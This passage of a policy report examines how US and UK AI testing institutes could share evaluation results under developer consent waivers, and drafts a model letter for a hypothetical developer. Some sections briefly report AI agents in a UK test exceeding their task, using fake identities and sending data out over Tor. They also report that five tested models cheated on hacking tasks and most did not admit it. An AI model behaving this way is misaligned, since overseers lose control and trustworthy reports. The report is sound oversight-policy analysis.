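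The government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
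|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged government discussions |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged government discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may use a model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential commercial information |

The government cited confidential commercial information only for the 28 messages, because it had drawn up the partner lists from developers' confidential customer lists. It did not claim that the framework contained any company's secrets, so its stated reasons for withholding the framework would remain even if every participating developer agreed to publication. The messages could also show whether any foreign institute was among the trusted partners.

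Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by early November on the government's refusal to release the seven-page framework. If a court ordered its release, outsiders could check whether the framework lets US officials pass a developer's results to an ally, and whether they must ask the developer first.

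## How far the waiver model fits AI evaluation results

Wexcombe could sign a letter much like Tarnwick's, allowing CAISI to share confidential files with the UK institute. But Tarnwick's letter relies on several facts about drugs that are only partly true of AI models.

### What a developer would get for signing

Tarnwick signs because it hopes to sell velnorimab in Switzerland sooner. Wexcombe, however, does not need approval from the UK institute, AISI, to sell its model in Britain. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, so it has no approval decision to speed up in return for a signature.

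Governments could offer market access instead. Britain could buy a model for its hospitals or power grid only after its institute had seen CAISI's results. This might work for a large customer, but a small country would have little to bargain with. This condition would also make signing the waiver less voluntary, and critics already make that complaint about the American framework.

Fewer repeated tests would help developers too. CEPA, a think tank, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes if every government develops its own standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also expects companies to prefer some harmonisation between institutes. Suppose five institutes each need two weeks of help from ten Wexcombe employees, or 100 person-weeks in total. If four of them accepted CAISI's results and each needed only two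 days of follow-up from the same ten employees, the total would fall to 36. But while testing is voluntary, Wexcombe can save even more time by turning those four institutes away, so the offer would become attractive only if refusing put the company at a disadvantage.

Early warnings look more promising. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers can improve their safety practices and emergency plans when they learn of new capabilities and risks from others. An institute could send regular warnings to developers who sign a waiver, drawing on its tests of other companies' models without naming the companies. It could not reserve the most serious warnings for them, though, because a dangerous weakness left unfixed in a non-signer's model would put the public at risk.

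Wexcombe would have to weigh these benefits against the risk that bad news spreads. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic reportedly came after another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports. It still had to switch off both models for every customer, because it could not block only foreigners at short notice. This episode may make a developer hesitate to let a second government read a similar finding.

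### Who owns an evaluation result

Tarnwick wrote its own file, and FDA wrote only the assessment. By contrast, when the institute evaluates an AI model, it produces nearly everything a foreign counterpart would want, but it can do so only because the developer gave it confidential access.

NIST's standard contract for joint research with companies, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), shows how an American agency might divide the rights. There is no public evidence that CAISI, which is part of NIST, uses it with AI developers. Both sides may use all data first produced in the joint work for their own purposes, subject to their other obligations. NIST may not give the company's own confidential information to anyone else without written consent, unless a law requires it. Each side gets 30 days to check anything the other plans to make public.

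On these terms, Wexcombe's 60% score would probably count as joint data. Most of each transcript would record CAISI's test, but any passages where the model repeated its hidden instructions or revealed how a safeguard works would contain Wexcombe's secrets. CAISI wrote the prompts that defeat the safeguards, but they reveal a weakness in Wexcombe's product. The 30-day check would not help Wexcombe much, because a confidential transfer to the UK institute does not make anything public.

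The law behind these contracts also treats the two kinds of information differently. Under GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, a federal laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the company. For findings that would be confidential if they had come from the company, the laboratory's director "may" provide protection, normally for up to five years. A developer that relied on this law alone would therefore have only discretionary protection for what CAISI discovered. NIST's model non-disclosure agreement lets NIST use a company's information only for internal experiments or evaluation, which would seem to rule out foreign sharing, at least for the information the company supplied.

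The institute may also have its own secrets. The UK institute keeps some details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. If a transcript contains a secret test question, Wexcombe cannot authorize the question's release by signing a waiver. WHO's separate forms for the two owners would work well here.

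Some results involve several developers. After AI agents attacked real targets during the UK institute's testing in July 2026, the institute reviewed 122 runs across several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the full records had needed a waiver, Anthropic could not have signed for OpenAI's part. Anthropic and the institute later published separate accounts of the Mythos 5 runs, so two parties can evidently hold and use the same result without settling who owns it.

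The practical answer is to avoid arguing about ownership. A letter can instead list the kinds of material and who must agree before each is shared.

### Leaks that harm the public

A leak of Tarnwick's cell-growing process would mainly hurt Tarnwick, but if Wexcombe's prompts leaked, a criminal could use them to get the model's help in attacking a hospital. Wexcombe can sign a letter accepting a risk to its own business, but it cannot accept a risk on the hospital's behalf. FDA's hold-harmless clause would not help the hospital either.

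A leak could also harm other developers. If Anthropic was right that other models shared the weaknesses found in June, a leaked prompt might work against models from companies that had never signed a waiver.

On the other hand, a safeguard weakness may stop being dangerous sooner than a manufacturing process loses its value. Once Wexcombe blocks the prompts, a leak does much less damage, although variations on them may still work. The timing of a transfer therefore matters more than it does for drugs.

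For AI results, the kind of secrecy promise that FDA requires is not enough, because the recipient's computer security also matters. Bot Mutiny reports that the UK institute discovered the July incident when its security staff saw data leaving a testing system through the Tor anonymity network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the incident involved agents exceeding their task rather than staff leaking a file. Still, it shows that even a well-funded institute can lose control of a test. The institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work.

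### New versions every few weeks

A drug stays much the same for years, and Project Orbis requires a new letter when a company applies to change it. AI developers change their products far more often. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic had also announced Mythos 5.1 that month, about three months after the export order on Mythos 5.

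If Wexcombe signed a waiver letter for "W-7", it would be unclear whether the letter covered W-7.1, a copy of W-7 with its safeguards removed, or W-7 with a new filter. These differences can change a result completely. For example, a prompt that defeats the old filter may fail against the new one, even though the model's hacking ability hasn't changed.

A new signature for every version would settle the question of scope, but institutes don't have time to wait for each one. If Wexcombe's lawyers needed two weeks to approve each letter, a foreign institute would lose almost half of a 30-day early-access period like the one in the American framework.

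### When the developer's permission is not enough

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who said this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.

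The administration then reversed its request, according to an 11 October newspaper report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request concerned models rather than test results, but a government that wants to examine a model before its allies do would presumably also object if CAISI sent them its most serious findings during that time.

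Export law can block sharing more firmly than a request can. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the June order's ban on foreign users also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. Mayer Brown considers the order legally novel because the Commerce Department had previously taken the view that using software remotely was not an export. It is uncertain whether the department would treat a transcript full of attack code as controlled technology. The department sends such orders as private letters, so a foreign institute might not know why it had stopped receiving results.

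FDA can also refuse to share Tarnwick's file, but drug companies rarely have to worry that a security agency will object. A developer's consent removes only one of several obstacles to sharing AI evaluation results, and a security agency's objection may be another.

### Models that anyone can download

Nobody needs a waiver to test a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. The UK's AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

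This gap limits how long some secrets are worth keeping. If W-7 solves 60% of the hacking exercises in March, then by autumn foreign institutes may be able to download a model that does about as well, and they would know roughly what W-7 could do without seeing its score. They still would not learn which prompts defeat Wexcombe's own safeguards, so that information could stay sensitive for as long as those prompts work.

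### A proposal for what to share

The most detailed public proposal is Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which considers what the British and American institutes should tell the wider international network. For each piece of information, it asks whether the information contains sensitive company secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold it from the network for now. Otherwise, they should judge case by case.

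| Thurnherr's advice | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| Judge case by case | Results of tests before release, once the model is out; results of tests after release; detailed test methods; early research; forecasts of risks and capabilities |
| Withhold from the network | Results before the model's release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, weights and other model secrets |

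Thurnherr thinks sharing would spare companies conflicting demands and help other institutes avoid duplicating work. Her main worry about company secrets is that developers who lose trust in an institute may stop giving it information, which many of them cannot be forced to provide. She says the institutes might still share withheld material with a trusted ally.

Adding developers' consent to her two tests would change the results. If Wexcombe agrees to a transfer, CAISI no longer risks losing Wexcombe's trust, but a leak would be just as dangerous. Consent could therefore justify sharing a score before release, but it would do little to justify sending working attack prompts to a dozen institutes.

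The proposal is weakest on timing. Results are often most useful to another government before release, when it can still prepare its defences, but Thurnherr would withhold them from the network then. Her exception for trusted allies helps Britain but not, say, Kenya. She also acknowledges that her categories are broad and need subdividing. For example, "evaluation results" covers both a summary score and a full transcript, although leaking the transcript could do much more harm.

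Other proposals are less specific about results. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* favours sharing institutional lessons, risk thresholds and incident definitions, most of which Thurnherr would also share by default. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that leading AI companies give information directly to the British government. An American institute would then not need to pass it on, but this would not cover weaknesses that only the American institute had found.

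No developer appears to have published a detailed objection to institutes sharing its results. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing summaries of its evaluations without sensitive details, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That commitment hints at what kind of sharing the company might accept. The clearest objection so far came from the White House and was about which government sees a model first.

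### Four ways to arrange consent

Under an AI scheme, an institute could ask the developer for consent each time, as FDA usually does, or once for many results, as in the PEPFAR letter. It could also refuse to test a model unless the developer agreed to sharing. Alternatively, a legislature could allow sharing without consent and require the institute to notify the developer.

| Design | Speed | Candour | Bad news | Leaks |
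|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case consent | Slow | Strong, because the developer controls each transfer | Poor, because the developer can refuse the worst results | Lowest risk |
| Standing consent | Fast | Fairly strong if the developer can limit details | Good if it signs before testing | Higher risk unless the consent limits details |
| Condition of testing | Fast | Weaker, because the developer may avoid testing | Good for tested models only | Similar to standing consent |
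| Law with notice | Fast once in force | Weakest while testing is voluntary | Best | Depends on the recipients and limits in the law |

The candour argument is stronger here than for drugs, because Wexcombe can decline testing or offer a version with its safeguards intact. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. The American request may explain that decision, but the refusal still shows how easily a voluntary test can fail to happen. If an institute made consent to sharing a condition of testing, companies could refuse the tests and leave it with no results to share.

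Under case-by-case consent, by contrast, Wexcombe would decide after seeing the result, when it knows how embarrassing it is. Comparisons between companies would suffer most. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK institute reported in July 2026 that all five leading models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it. If each developer could have removed its own model from such a report, readers might have seen results only for the models that behaved best.

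Standing consent avoids much of this if the developer signs before testing starts. Wexcombe would not yet know the results, so it could not withhold only the bad ones. But sensitive material could then be shared automatically. The consent letter can address this by allowing immediate sharing of summaries while holding back the prompts.

A law that allows sharing with notice to the developer is the best design for an emergency, because the developer cannot block the sharing. It would be a poor general rule while testing remains voluntary, since developers could respond by giving institutes less. If a government made testing compulsory, this objection would be much weaker, though developers might still give inspectors as little help as they could. Requiring notice would also improve on Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, whose paragraph on foreign regulators does not require anyone to ask the company.

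The best arrangement for now is probably for developers to give standing consent to sharing summaries and separate permission for sharing anything that works as an attack, with a narrow exception for urgent danger. Governments could put that exception in law, or developers could agree to it in advance.

### A letter for Wexcombe

FDA's model letter would need several new clauses to do this. Wexcombe's version might read:

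> To the Center for AI Standards and Innovation
>
> 1. You may share the results of your tests on our model W-7 with the UK AI Security Institute, solely so that it can assess and reduce risks from the model. The institute may not pass them to anyone else without our written consent.
> 2. This letter covers every version of W-7 that you begin testing in the next twelve months, including versions with reduced safeguards. We may exclude a version only by writing to you before you begin testing it.
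> 3. You may send a summary at once. It may give scores, the kind of task and your view of the danger, but not instructions for repeating the result.
> 4. You may send transcripts five working days after notifying us. Within that time, we may ask you to remove passages that reveal how our model or its safeguards work.
> 5. You may send prompts or code that defeat our safeguards only after you confirm that we have fixed the weakness, or after we sign a separate permission.
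> 6. If you find an urgent danger to life or critical infrastructure in the United Kingdom, you may immediately send what the institute needs to defend against it, whatever clauses 4 and 5 say. You will tell us within one day.
> 7. Before you send anything, the institute must agree to keep it on systems at least as secure as yours, limit it to named staff, and report any suspected leak to you and to us within one day.
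> 8. We do not consent on behalf of other developers or of anyone who owns a secret test. This letter does not replace an export licence or any other government permission.
> 9. You will send us a monthly list of what you have shared.
> 10. We may withdraw this letter at any time, but not for tests that you have already begun.
>
> Dorothy Kemble, General Counsel, Wexcombe

Clauses 2 and 10 stop Wexcombe from backing out after it learns of a bad result. It can still refuse, but only before the test, so a refusal gives no information about what CAISI will find. Clause 9 also gives Wexcombe the list, which Tarnwick never receives.

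A developer would probably resist Clause 6 most, because CAISI alone decides what counts as urgent. Wexcombe could ask for a narrower definition, but it should not ask for a veto, since its interests and the public's are most likely to conflict when a danger is urgent.

Clause 7 would also need a separate agreement between the institutes, because a letter to CAISI cannot by itself bind the UK institute. Wexcombe can still make its consent depend on British security measures.

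### One dangerous result before release

Suppose Wexcombe signs in February 2027 and plans to release W-7 on 31 March. On Wednesday 3 March, CAISI finds that a version with its safeguards removed can take over a simulated waterworks without human help. It succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the pump-control software. CAISI also finds prompts that make the ordinary version of W-7 do the same.

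CAISI sends the UK institute a summary that afternoon. It includes the success rate and the fact that the target was a waterworks, but not the flaw or the prompts. CAISI also notifies Wexcombe that it wants to send the transcripts.

The next day, CAISI learns that several British water companies use the same control software. It invokes clause 6 and describes the flaw to the UK institute, so that the companies can disconnect the affected pumps from the internet. It doesn't send the prompts, because the companies don't need them for that. Clause 1 bans the institute from passing results on, so it cannot warn the water companies without Wexcombe's written consent. Wexcombe agrees within hours, but a better draft of clause 6 would let the institute pass on urgent warnings without asking. CAISI also warns the American company that makes the control software. Wexcombe's letter doesn't restrict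 this warning, because it covers only foreign sharing.

Wexcombe asks CAISI to remove two passages in which W-7 repeats its hidden instructions. On 10 March the UK institute gets the rest of the transcripts and starts checking whether the model would attack other kinds of equipment in the same way. Wexcombe blocks the prompts on 19 March. CAISI confirms the fix on 22 March and then sends the prompts to the UK institute, which has nine days before the release to look for variations that still work.

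With case-by-case consent, CAISI would have had to ask Wexcombe before sending even the summary. If Wexcombe's lawyers had taken ten working days to reply, the UK institute would have heard nothing until 17 March, two weeks before the release. Wexcombe might also have refused, because a British warning about waterworks could have spoiled its launch.

Suppose the White House asks CAISI on 3 March to keep all results on W-7 inside the US government until American water companies are safe. Neither Wexcombe's letter nor clause 6 would then make any difference. In the autumn of 2026, 17 days passed between the first report of the White House's request about British testing and the report of its reversal. A delay of the same length would last until 20 March, leaving British waterworks exposed to the flaw even though Wexcombe had agreed to the warning in advance.
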